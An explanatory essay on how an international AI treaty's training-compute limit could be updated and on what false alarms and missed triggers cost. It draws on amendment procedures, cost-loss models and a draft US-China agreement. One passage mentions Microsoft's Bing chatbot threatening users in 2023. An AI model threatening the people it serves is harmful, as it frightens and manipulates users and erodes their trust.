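# False Alarms and Missed Triggers in Updating an AI Treaty: What Each Error Costs

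## How an AI treaty would be updated, and the two ways to get it wrong

Researchers and campaign groups have drafted several treaties under which states would restrict building the most powerful AI systems. Most of them set a training limit, which caps the computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a chip performs. More computation tends to produce a more capable model, and it takes large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals and found thresholds for regulation between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists outright bans that begin at thresholds from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report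 2026*, so some drafts would forbid training runs that companies already carry out, while others would allow even larger ones.

No treaty of this kind is in force. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are at an early stage of talks, and none of their steps so far limits what anyone may train. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, they announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits, which was to meet by November. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would trigger the channel's use. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the dialogue would share testing methods (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation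 and competition*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen and, according to Bessent, agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). As of 28 November, neither side had explained how that would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The leaders planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

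### Why a fixed limit goes out of date

Suppose that a treaty bans training runs above L FLOP and the limit never changes. Developers keep improving their algorithms and training data, so the same computation yields a more capable model every year. If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, then after t years a developer training at the limit can build a model that would have taken L × gᵗ FLOP when the treaty was signed. To keep capability at its original level, states would have to lower the limit to L ÷ gᵗ. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that gpt-oss-20b does substantially better than the much older GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, although both took the same computation to train.

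The size of g is in dispute. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates from 3 to 60. At the low figure, a training run that needed 10,000 top-end chips in 2022 needed only about 1,000 two years later, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) works out. Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI offers a best guess of 10, with an 80% range from 2 to 50, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". The high figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*; MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett also works. For a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, two years of neglect would have these effects:

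| Efficiency gain per year | What the old limit now allows, in day-one FLOP | Limit that would hold capability steady |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 9 × 10²⁴ | about 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 10× | 10²⁶ | 10²² |
| 60× | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | about 2.8 × 10²⁰ |

Researchers measured these rates while the computation used for AI was growing fast, and a treaty would stop that growth. Some innovations improve efficiency more at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that two of them could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023, which suggests that efficiency would rise more slowly under a cap. It would probably still rise, however. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) checked how many known innovations needed more computation than various caps would allow, and concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow progress dramatically.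 The limit therefore has to come down over time, but nobody knows how fast. To hold capability steady for two years, the treaty's technical body might have to choose between dividing the limit by nine and dividing it by several thousand.

Developers can also make models more capable without reaching the training limit. They can let a finished model compute for longer on each question, train a new model on the outputs of an old one, or fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the original computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes all of these methods, and *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that a rule aimed at long running times would become outdated in the same way as a training limit. An update may therefore need to change what the treaty measures as well as where it sets the limit.

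### Three routes to a new limit

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has yet to enter into force, provides two ways of changing its text, both described in a commentary on its Article VII hosted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The more demanding way is full amendment. Any state may propose an amendment, and if a majority of the parties want to consider it, the treaty's Director-General calls an amendment conference. To be adopted, the amendment needs yes votes from a majority of all parties and no votes against. Every state that voted yes must then ratify it, and it takes effect for all parties 30 days after the last of those states does so. A government can therefore block an amendment either by voting no or by voting yes and never ratifying.

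A simplified procedure covers technical and administrative details, such as the list of monitoring stations. The Director-General has 60 days to evaluate what a proposed change would do. The Executive Council has 90 days from receiving the proposal to recommend for or against it. If the Council recommends the change and no state objects within a further 90 days, the change is approved. It normally takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval. If any state objects, the full conference decides at its next session, by consensus or, failing that, by two thirds of the states present and voting.

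When nobody objects, these periods add up to about 360 days. That delay is tolerable for a list of seismic stations, but a training limit that was right when proposed would be three times too loose when it took effect if g is 3, and ten times too loose if g is 10. The delay matters even more where no limit applies. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that leading models improve in a year by roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Drafters could choose the number that will be right when the limit takes effect, but then they would have to agree on g. They would also have to agree that a training limit is a technical detail. The test-ban treaty excludes its rules on on-site inspections from the simplified procedure, and a state whose companies stand to lose from a lower training limit could argue that lowering it is just as political.

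The remaining route is to let an expert body decide. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would leave the decision to the states, which would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the limit. Scholefield and colleagues report that other researchers want a revision every couple of months, which seems hard for diplomats to manage. There is a precedent within one legal order, the EU's, where the European Commission can change the AI Act's FLOP threshold by delegated act, without the approval of the full Parliament. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that this leaves open how an expert panel would pick the new number. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would let a technical body act quickly, but any member of an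 Executive Council of states could veto its changes, and emergency changes would need the Council's approval to last beyond thirty days.

### Binding and advisory triggers

A trigger is a finding or event that changes treaty obligations or starts the process of changing them. A binding trigger changes obligations without a new decision by governments, while an advisory trigger produces a recommendation that governments may adopt or ignore.

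Suppose a treaty rule cuts the training limit tenfold whenever a model reaches a reference score with a tenth of the computation that score used to require. If the rule is binding, it could take effect within days. But it would also tighten the limit when a developer had tuned a model to the test, which raises the score without a matching rise in other abilities, and governments would have no chance to catch the mistake first. Binding triggers therefore risk false alarms, in which obligations tighten against a danger that was not coming. If the same finding is only advisory, ministers may delay because companies at home protest, a rival might cheat, and experts admit to doubts. While they argue, the limit becomes looser in effect, since the same amount of computation can train a more capable model. The risk with advisory triggers is a missed trigger, in which states fail to tighten obligations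 before a danger that was coming.

These are tendencies that people can counteract. Governments that fear a binding trigger may set its threshold so high that it is never reached, and experts who know that their finding will halt projects overnight may be reluctant to make it. Ministers can also panic and adopt a weak recommendation. Much depends on what happens if nobody acts. Under the test-ban treaty's simplified procedure, a change that the Council has endorsed becomes binding unless a state objects.

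Better evidence would reduce both errors, but current tests of AI models are a poor basis for either kind of trigger. Scholefield and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which holds that such tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be harmless. A model that can answer questions about biology, for example, may be unable to help a novice build a weapon. Righetti therefore wants tests convincing enough to prove danger to policymakers, while Miotti and Wasil would require developers to supply evidence of safety. With tests this weak, a treaty that demands proof of danger will mostly err by missing triggers, and one that demands proof of safety will mostly err by raising false alarms.

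### What each error costs, and who pays

There are four possible outcomes, depending on whether a danger was coming and whether states tightened the rules.

| | A danger was coming | No danger was coming |
|---|---|---|
| **States tighten** | Timely tightening: they pay for restraint and avoid the harm | False alarm: they pay for restraint and avoid nothing |
| **States do not tighten** | Missed trigger: the harm may follow | Sound inaction: development goes on at no loss |

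In a false alarm, the public loses whatever the forbidden models would have contributed, for instance in medicine or by taking over dangerous work. The size of that loss depends on the treaty's design. The regime Barnett describes would let people keep using existing models, so they would lose only the improvements. But if states stopped trusting the devices that monitor chips, they might have to switch the chips off, and people would also lose the benefits they already have. Companies, their shareholders and their lenders would be left with data centres built on the expectation of continued progress.

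A false alarm also harms the treaty itself. Governments accept restraint because they believe a danger justifies it, and those that gave up the most for nothing have grounds to veto the next cut, turn inspectors away or leave. The technical body also loses credibility with them. Through this cry-wolf effect, a false alarm may contribute to a missed trigger years later.

A missed trigger would harm countries outside the treaty as well as the states that made the mistake. Some of the damage could come before anyone is hurt. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are easy to copy, since those of the top open models come to about one terabyte. Ordinary training already leaves many copies on many chips. A government that deleted every copy could not prove it to its rivals, and Barnett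 calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. States that had failed to stop one large training run would have to monitor every small cluster of chips able to run the model.

Barnett rates the development and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, and a state's refusal of inspections as reversible. If that is right, a false alarm is usually the less harmful mistake, because states can raise the limit again. But the ratings are one author's judgement, and some losses from a false alarm are permanent, such as the death of a patient whose treatment was delayed. The argument is also weaker for lesser harms. If the danger is a wave of AI-assisted fraud, states can tighten the rules a year late and recover, and a needless halt could easily do more harm than the delay. The balance between the harms of the two errors sets the action level, which is the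 probability of danger above which tightening the rules is justified.

### Why the errors are hard to see

Nothing visible happens when a trigger is missed. The technical body meets and finds insufficient reason to act. A company may already have trained the dangerous model without any official knowing, or the ability may lie unused in a public model until somebody fine-tunes it. Barnett sees no clear "points of no return" that would warn governments in time, and thinks they may learn of a threshold only after crossing it. Politics may add to the delay. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global rules may become feasible only in a crisis.

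False alarms are hard to identify for a different reason. Suppose that experts put the chance of a danger at 20%, and states tighten the treaty enough to prevent it if it is real. No disaster follows whether the danger was real or imaginary, so the experts have no reason to change their estimate. If the states had done nothing, a year without a disaster would have been weak evidence that the danger was imaginary. If a real danger had a 50% chance of causing a disaster within the year, the estimate would fall from 20% to about 11%.

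The cost of restraint shows up immediately in company accounts. Critics can point to the losses and to the absence of any disaster, so a successful restriction looks like a mistake. This is known as the prevention paradox. Later evidence can sometimes help show whether the restriction was needed. A country outside the treaty may train a model above the limit without causing harm, or researchers may find a way to test directly for the suspected ability. Until then, states that tightened the limit in time look the same as states that reacted to a false alarm, because both have spent money and seen no catastrophe.

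## A worked example: when should an expert body cut a training limit?

Suppose an AI treaty is in force and its technical body has to decide whether to cut the training limit for one year. The numbers here are illustrative. If the body cuts the limit, the treaty's members lose C = 1, where one unit stands for a year of forgone medicines, idle data centres and slower growth. If a dangerous model is on the way and nobody stops it, they lose L = 50. Assume for now that the cut would prevent all of that loss.

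If the states tighten the limit, they lose 1 whether or not the danger is real. If they leave it alone, they lose 50 with probability p, an expected loss of 50p. Tightening has the lower expected loss when 50p is greater than 1, so the action level is C/L, or 2%.

Weather forecasters use the same rule. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply it to Aesop's shepherd boy. If six villagers each give up an hour's work worth $10, responding to his cry costs $60. If a wolf would otherwise kill three sheep worth $200 each, the response saves $600. The boy should therefore shout whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%, and as many as nine in ten of his alarms could be false even if he makes no mistakes.

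### Why most alarms can be false

Before any testing, the technical body puts the chance of danger at 2%. That is exactly the action level, so tightening and doing nothing cost the same on average. The body then runs a test that detects 90% of real dangers and wrongly flags 10% of harmless cases. Over 10,000 such decisions, the results would look like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
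| **Danger is real** | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| **No danger** | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| **Total** | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

After an alarm, the chance of danger is 180 out of 1,160, or 15.5%. This is almost eight times the action level, so states should tighten the limit. Yet about 84% of the alarms are false, because harmless cases far outnumber dangerous ones and even a small error rate produces many false alarms. A body that tested ten harmless models a year would have a 65% chance of raising at least one false alarm.

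Following the test is still far better than ignoring it. The average loss is 0.216 per decision, with 0.116 from the cuts and 0.1 from dangers that the test misses. Always tightening or never tightening would each give an average loss of 1. But a government that judged the body by its record would see more than five false alarms for every true one, and might conclude that the experts were incompetent.

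How much an alarm means also depends on how likely the danger was beforehand:

| Chance before the test | After an alarm | After no alarm | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1.8% | 0.02% | Never tighten |
| 2% | 15.5% | 0.2% | Follow the test |
| 10% | 50% | 1.2% | Follow the test |
| 20% | 69% | 2.7% | Always tighten |

Two experts who agree completely about the quality of the test can therefore disagree about what to do when it raises an alarm. Better tests reduce that disagreement but do not remove it.

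### Adding the cost of lost trust

So far, a false alarm has cost only a year of needless restraint. Let D be what it costs later through the cry-wolf effect. Tightening may also fail to prevent the whole loss, for instance because some developers cheat or move abroad, so let k be the fraction of the loss that it averts. The expected costs are now:

- **If states tighten:** C + (1 − p)D + p(1 − k)L
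- **If they do not:** pL

Tightening is cheaper when p is greater than (C + D)/(kL + D). With C = 1 and L = 50, the action level moves as follows:

| Fraction averted (k) | Trust cost (D) | Action level | Tighten at 15.5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% | Yes |
| 1 | 4 | 9.3% | Yes |
| 1 | 9 | 16.9% | No |
| 0.5 | 0 | 4% | Yes |
| 0.5 | 4 | 17.2% | No |

When the cut is fully effective, the decision changes at D = 8. We can judge whether that is large by converting D into a probability. A false alarm does later harm because governments may then ignore a real danger. If the harm from that danger would also be 50, D = 8 means that the false alarm has raised the chance of suffering it by 16 percentage points, which would be a lot of damage from one mistake. Researchers have measured how false alarms affect people's response to US tornado warnings, but nobody has such data for governments under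 an AI treaty.

The technical body has some influence over D. *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023) reports that people who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond just as well to the next warning. But warnings become less effective over time for hazards that produce many false alarms. The paper is about warnings to the public, who have little reason to misunderstand an honest explanation, whereas a government whose companies have lost money may have such a reason.

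Roulston and Smith let the share of people who obey a warning depend on how sure forecasters must be to issue one, instead of adding a fixed cost. If forecasters warn at the slightest risk, hardly anyone obeys, and the warnings prevent little even though obeying them costs little. In the simplest version of the model, forecasts of every probability are equally common, and the share who obey equals the probability at which warnings begin. It is then best to start warning at a probability of about 58%, even if C is close to zero. The UK Met Office used a similar figure, 60%, for its early warnings of severe weather.

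Applying the 58% figure to AI would be a mistake. In the model, waiting for more certainty saves less than 5% when confident forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, because forecasters then issue few warnings for anyone to obey. Confident forecasts about dangerous AI models will probably be rare too. A technical body that waited until it was nearly sure might keep its reputation but hardly ever cut the limit.

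### Does a large enough loss justify any alarm?

The researcher Katja Grace points out on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet that if a wolf attack is a hundred times worse than a needless response, it is worth accepting up to 99 false alarms to prevent one attack. Some people fear that AI could cause human extinction. If L is that large, C/L is practically zero, and the faintest suspicion seems to justify a cut.

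The trust term changes this conclusion, because D grows with L. Suppose a false alarm raises the chance of missing a later danger of the same size by d. Then D = dL, and the action level is (C + dL)/(kL + dL). As L grows, C matters less and the action level approaches d/(k + d). With d = 8% and k = 1, the action level is 9.3% when L is 50 and 7.4% when L is 5,000, and it stays at about 7.4% for any larger L. A huge loss makes it more important both to prevent the present danger and to keep governments willing to respond to the next one.

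This reply fails if states have only one decision to make before a catastrophe, because they then have no reason to save their credibility for later, and the case for acting on a weak alarm is as strong as it first appeared. It also fails if false alarms do not reduce trust.

The size of L matters even less if cutting the limit does not work. With L = 50, a cut that averts only 2% of the loss is never worth making. If the cut makes the danger worse, for example by driving developers into secret projects, a larger L is a reason against it.

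### What a thirty-day expiry changes

Under the thirty-day rule that Scher and colleagues propose for emergency changes, the first period of restraint would cost about 0.08. Suppose investigators can establish within that time whether the danger is real. If it is, states keep the lower limit for the rest of the year, which adds the remaining 0.92; otherwise, the cut lapses. The expected cost of restraint is then 0.08 + 0.92p. At a 15.5% chance of danger, that is about 0.22, down from 1. Without a trust cost, the action level falls from 2% to about 0.17%.

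All of this saving comes from what the investigators learn. If they learn nothing and member states keep renewing the cut, those states bear the full yearly cost. If the states let it lapse instead, they bear about 8% of that cost. If the danger is equally likely to occur at any time in the year, they also avoid about 8% of the loss, so the action level returns to 2%.

The review can be useful even if it is imperfect. If the body runs a second test that is as accurate as the first and makes independent errors, another alarm raises the chance of danger from 15.5% to 62%, while a clean result lowers it to 2%. But the errors may well have a common cause. If a developer has tuned a model to the kind of question both tests use, the second alarm adds little information.

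An expiry date also reduces the burden of restraint more than it protects trust. If D stays at 9, the thirty-day version lowers the action level only from 16.9% to 15.6%, still just above the 15.5% that follows an alarm. D might fall if the body explains why it let the cut lapse. It might also rise over time, since the body may tighten the limit often if doing so for a month does little harm.

### Losses that cannot be undone

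In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued that a society which expects to learn more should be reluctant to take steps it cannot reverse, as Gollier, Jullien and Treich recount in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (2000). People who leave an old forest standing can still fell it next year, but they cannot quickly restore it after felling it. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping such a choice open. For AI, this favours tightening the training limit early, since states cannot recall a model that has spread.

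Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to investment. A company that could not recover the money it spends on a factory may be wise to wait for better information before building it, even if the factory looks profitable today. Their argument favours delaying a cut to the training limit when the cut itself has costs that nobody can recover.

Suppose an alarm has put the chance of danger at 15.5%, and states could comply with a cut only by scrapping data centres, a loss of 3. A study will show within a month whether the danger is real. If states wait, they avoid that loss in the 84% of cases in which the alarm is false, which is worth about 2.5 on average. But if a real danger has a chance h of striking during the month, waiting also adds an expected loss of 0.155 × 50 × h, or about 7.8h. They should therefore wait if h is below about a third and act if it is above. States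 can avoid much of this dilemma by suspending training and leaving the machines in place.

Gollier and colleagues asked whether a society should take more or fewer precautions today if scientists will soon know more. In their model, people consume a product that may turn out to be toxic, and the harm depends on how much of it accumulates over two periods. New findings arrive between the periods. Better science is a reason to consume more at first, because people can cut back later if the findings are bad. But better science also makes the future less predictable, since people will react strongly to the findings, and cautious people prepare for that by consuming less now.

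The balance depends on the function v that converts consumption x into welfare. Its degree of risk aversion is A = −v″/v′. Its degree of prudence, which determines how much people save against an uncertain future, is P = −v‴/v″. Where the model gives a definite answer, better science justifies more precaution today only if P is greater than 2A. In a commonly used family of functions, A = γ/x and P = (γ + 1)/x, where γ is a constant that measures risk aversion, so the condition is that γ is less than 1. Estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100.

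If the condition holds, irreversibility strengthens the case for precaution. In a numerical example with γ = 0.5, the prospect of better information reduced early consumption from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 when people could not remove the toxin later. With γ = 2, the effects worked against each other, so the result was ambiguous. The model fits a harm that builds up gradually, such as the spread of capable models, better than it fits a sudden jump in capability. Still, it shows that expecting to know more soon is not in itself an argument for either side.

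### What economists conclude about delay

The worked example uses assumed values for C and L. Some economists have tried to derive the trade-off for AI from how much people value consumption and staying alive.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones of Stanford asked when a society should continue rapid AI development and when it should stop. One version of the model assumes very fast economic growth and a 1% chance each year that AI kills everyone. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare (γ = 1), people will accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 50-fold rise in consumption, according to SIEPR's *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?*. With γ at 2 or 3, the acceptable risk drops to 2% or less, because people who are already comfortable gain little from further consumption (Jones 2025). But if AI would also halve death rates, even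 people with γ = 3 would accept a risk of about 25%, because they would be weighing the chance of early death against a chance of longer life.

These figures are action levels, since a society should stop only if the risk exceeds them. They range from 2% to 33% depending on how much people value extra consumption and on what AI does for medicine, so economics does not supply a single number for a treaty to adopt. A society with γ = 2 would accept very little risk from AI, yet the work of Gollier and colleagues implies that, unless the harm is irreversible, the same society should respond to the prospect of better science by being slightly less careful today.

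A related question is how much to spend on safety if development goes ahead. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US output per person. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) calculates the best ratio of safety spending to consumption by multiplying three quantities: how strongly the risk responds to spending, the size of the risk, and the value of a remaining lifetime in years of consumption. Cautious values of 0.01, 1% and 180 give a ratio of 1.8%. The full model gives 15.8% of GDP under its baseline assumptions and at least 1% in most scenarios, without counting future generations. Spending is not worthwhile when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. The same test applies to a cut in the training limit, which is why k matters so much in the trust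 formula.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, is more favourable to delay. In their model, society learns about a technology's dangers over time, and the best policy is usually to adopt it slowly at first and faster later. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Companies move too fast when they do not bear all the damage they cause. Gollier and Treich (2003) argue, for a similar reason, that precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy or when pollution is global. This helps explain why states might need a treaty.

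The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the strongest case against long delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). About 170,000 people die every day, and he assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, could prevent most of these deaths. If so, a thirty-day delay would allow about five million deaths. His simplest model assumes a remaining life expectancy of 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 years if it arrives safely. On those numbers, launching it increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%.

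Waiting becomes attractive when safety research can reduce the danger. Suppose the risk starts at 20%. Under Bostrom's formula, the best delay is zero if research reduces that risk by 1% a year, about eight months at 10%, and about two and a half years at 50%. At 90%, it falls to about 15 months because the work is finished sooner. These results count only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, and including them could justify much longer delays.

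Bostrom also finds that a policy that responds to safety tests does better than a delay fixed in advance, which supports using triggers. He finds too that a pause tends to do the most good once a highly capable system exists and researchers can study it, whereas a training limit stops states from building that system. This counts against a low limit, but only if developers can keep control of the finished system. If someone might steal or copy it, stopping earlier is safer.

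Bostrom also lists ways in which a pause could backfire. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause later, which is the loss D represents. If experts call for a pause and no catastrophe follows, they may lose credibility even if governments ignored the call, in which case an advisory trigger does not protect the technical body from the cry-wolf effect. A temporary pause may also become permanent, which would make C much larger than the loss from a single year's pause. Bostrom thinks this danger is greatest under a strict global ban.

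### How much evidence to demand

These calculations need a value for p, and some researchers doubt that anyone can provide one. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that "the whole idea of estimating the probability of AGI risk is not meaningful", because there are no past cases to calibrate against. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most tasks.) They argue that policymakers should not act on speculative estimates. Narayanan also signed an article by Rishi Bommasani and others that says a "highly committal policy" needs a high standard of evidence.

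Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, quote both works and object that such a standard favours inaction. Companies decide what they disclose, and Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are hard to measure, and a good record can be misleading, as it was for the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost after nine successful launches. The tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues also note that Bommasani's article did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to AI companies, although this does not show that its argument is wrong.

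The disagreement is smaller than it may seem. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. Process rules include duties to register models, assess risks and report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they mainly argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence. A training limit is a substantive rule, so their paper gives only limited support to cutting one on weak evidence.

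Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a figure such as 15.5% can look far more precise than it is. The 2% starting point was invented, and a real technical body would have little better than expert opinion to replace it. But even if states decline to estimate p, they still have to decide whether to cut the limit. If they accept that C is 1 and L is 50 and leave the limit unchanged, they are acting as if the chance of danger were below 2%.

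A rough range may be enough for some decisions. Suppose experts can say only that p lies somewhere between 0.5% and 20%. They then cannot tell whether to cut the limit for a year, because the action level of 2% falls inside that range. A duty to register large training runs might cost 0.005 and avert a tenth of the loss by giving earlier warning. Its action level would be 0.005/(0.1 × 50), or 0.1%, so it would be worth adopting anywhere in the range. The standard of evidence should therefore rise with the cost of the measure and with the damage a mistake would do to trust. Both camps could accept that principle and still disagree about how much a particular cut would cost.

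### Who should set the numbers

AI experts are best placed to estimate p and k. They have no special authority over C and L, which depend on how people value growth, health and survival, and D is partly a judgement about politics. If the technical body announces only "alarm" or "no alarm", it makes all of these judgements for the governments. Roulston and Smith recommend that forecasters publish probabilities and leave the decision to others. Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Credible Forecast Guidance in a Cost-Loss Game*, cite some evidence that this helps. In the studies they cite, people made better decisions when they received probabilities as well as a best guess, though not the best possible decisions. With published probabilities, governments could agree on an action level before any particular company or country stood to lose from it.

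*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Oxford and other institutions, found little support among AI experts for letting any single group set thresholds. In autumn 2024 it invited 379 experts, of whom 166 took part, to rate statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Having companies alone set thresholds scored −1.43, and having governments alone do so scored −0.42. Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people scored +1.08. The experts worried about conflicts of interest (+1.54) and expected that companies might play down risks (+1.44).

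The survey asked about AI thresholds in general, so it is only indirect evidence about a treaty. Still, its results weigh against a simple binding trigger based on computation. The experts agreed that training computation alone should not determine whether a model is unacceptably risky (+1.20). They were divided even on using it to select models for closer scrutiny, with an average of −0.17 in the private sector and +0.79 elsewhere. They supported pausing development when a model has abilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards (+1.27). But they were neutral on average (0.00) about automatically barring the release of a model that exceeds a risk threshold, mainly because they did not trust current methods of estimating risk.

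## A draft US-China agreement whose emergency changes lapse after thirty days

One draft treaty lets an expert body tighten the rules at once but leaves the final decision to governments a month later. Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published it in November 2025, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They describe its numbers as best guesses and accept that neither the United States nor China is worried enough to sign it yet. But the draft is specific enough that one can trace, day by day, what would happen after an alarm.

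### What the draft limits

The agreement is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore limit computation:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
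| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors from both the US and China must approve the run in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Later training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

A run of 10²² FLOP takes about a week on sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about two years. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. Any larger group of chips would have to be in a declared, monitored facility.

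These limits are low enough that the developer of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, could not train it again under the agreement, because it took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by then. People could keep using them, since many have public weights that no state can recall, but the limit of 10²³ FLOP on later training would prevent large improvements. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because each improvement weakens a limit counted in FLOP.

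### Thirty days, step by step

Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council starts with two members, the US and China, and decides by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body employs the experts, and each Council member can veto its decisions. Under Article III, the Director-General, who heads the technical body, may immediately change the training limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research if "inaction poses a security risk". Any such change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The draft does not define "security risk".

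Gradual progress would rarely require this emergency power. If training efficiency grows by between 3 and 60 times a year, a fixed limit becomes 9% to 40% looser in effect over thirty days. Correcting that can wait for an ordinary decision, but correcting for a sudden jump in efficiency cannot. For example, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2.

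Suppose the technical body is checking a reported training run and finds a method that seems to cut the computation needed by a factor of ten. The Director-General then lowers every training limit tenfold.

| Day | What happens | Error it guards against | Error it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The lower limits take effect | Missed trigger, since nobody can exploit the method at full scale while diplomats talk | False alarm, since the experts may have misread the result |
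| 1–29 | Experts repeat the tests and both governments study the evidence | Both, if the tests are informative | A long wait that teaches nobody anything |
| 30, if both governments approve | The lower limits stay, with no end date | Missed trigger | A false alarm that is hard to reverse |
| 30, if either government vetoes | The old limits return | False alarm | Missed trigger |

If the Council cannot agree, the emergency change lapses, so the default favours development. The World Health Organization's emergency recommendations also lapse by default, after three months. By contrast, a change under the test-ban treaty's simplified procedure passes unless a state objects, and under the Iran nuclear deal UN sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

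The thirty days are most useful if investigators learn something, and the draft helps by requiring the technical body to pass all its information to both governments. It helps less when the evidence is in a hidden facility. The state concerned must admit inspectors within 24 hours of an approved request, but the Council must approve requests by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own suspected sites.

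If the lower limits are approved on day 30, either government can veto a later proposal to raise them again. Scher and colleagues regard this veto as protection against short-term pressure to weaken the agreement. But if the alarm was false, one government could keep the lower limits in place only because they hurt its rival more.

After a veto on day 30, a developer with 1,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about twelve days, by the drafters' estimates of chip speed, so a model trained with the new method could be finished by day 42. The agreement reduces this danger by still requiring an American and a Chinese inspector to sign off on every run above 10²² FLOP. If China vetoes the lower limits, the American inspector can refuse each large Chinese run, and a Chinese inspector can do the same in the US. For these runs, a trigger is missed only if both governments make a mistake.

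That safeguard does not cover runs below 10²² FLOP. If a new method made such small runs dangerous, only a general change to the limits would bring them under control, and a single government could end that change after a month. A single government could also end changes to the research rules or the permitted size of unmonitored clusters after a month.

Article III gives each Council member a veto over the technical body's decisions, but it also provides that emergency changes last thirty days, so it is unclear whether a government could use its veto to end one early. The article also doesn't forbid the Director-General from issuing the same change again on day 31. Repeated renewals could therefore keep an emergency change in force indefinitely, or at least until a government vetoed them.

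The Director-General may be reluctant to use the power at all. The post has a four-year term, renewable once, and both governments must agree on the appointment. An angry government could not remove the Director-General on its own, but it could refuse a second term.

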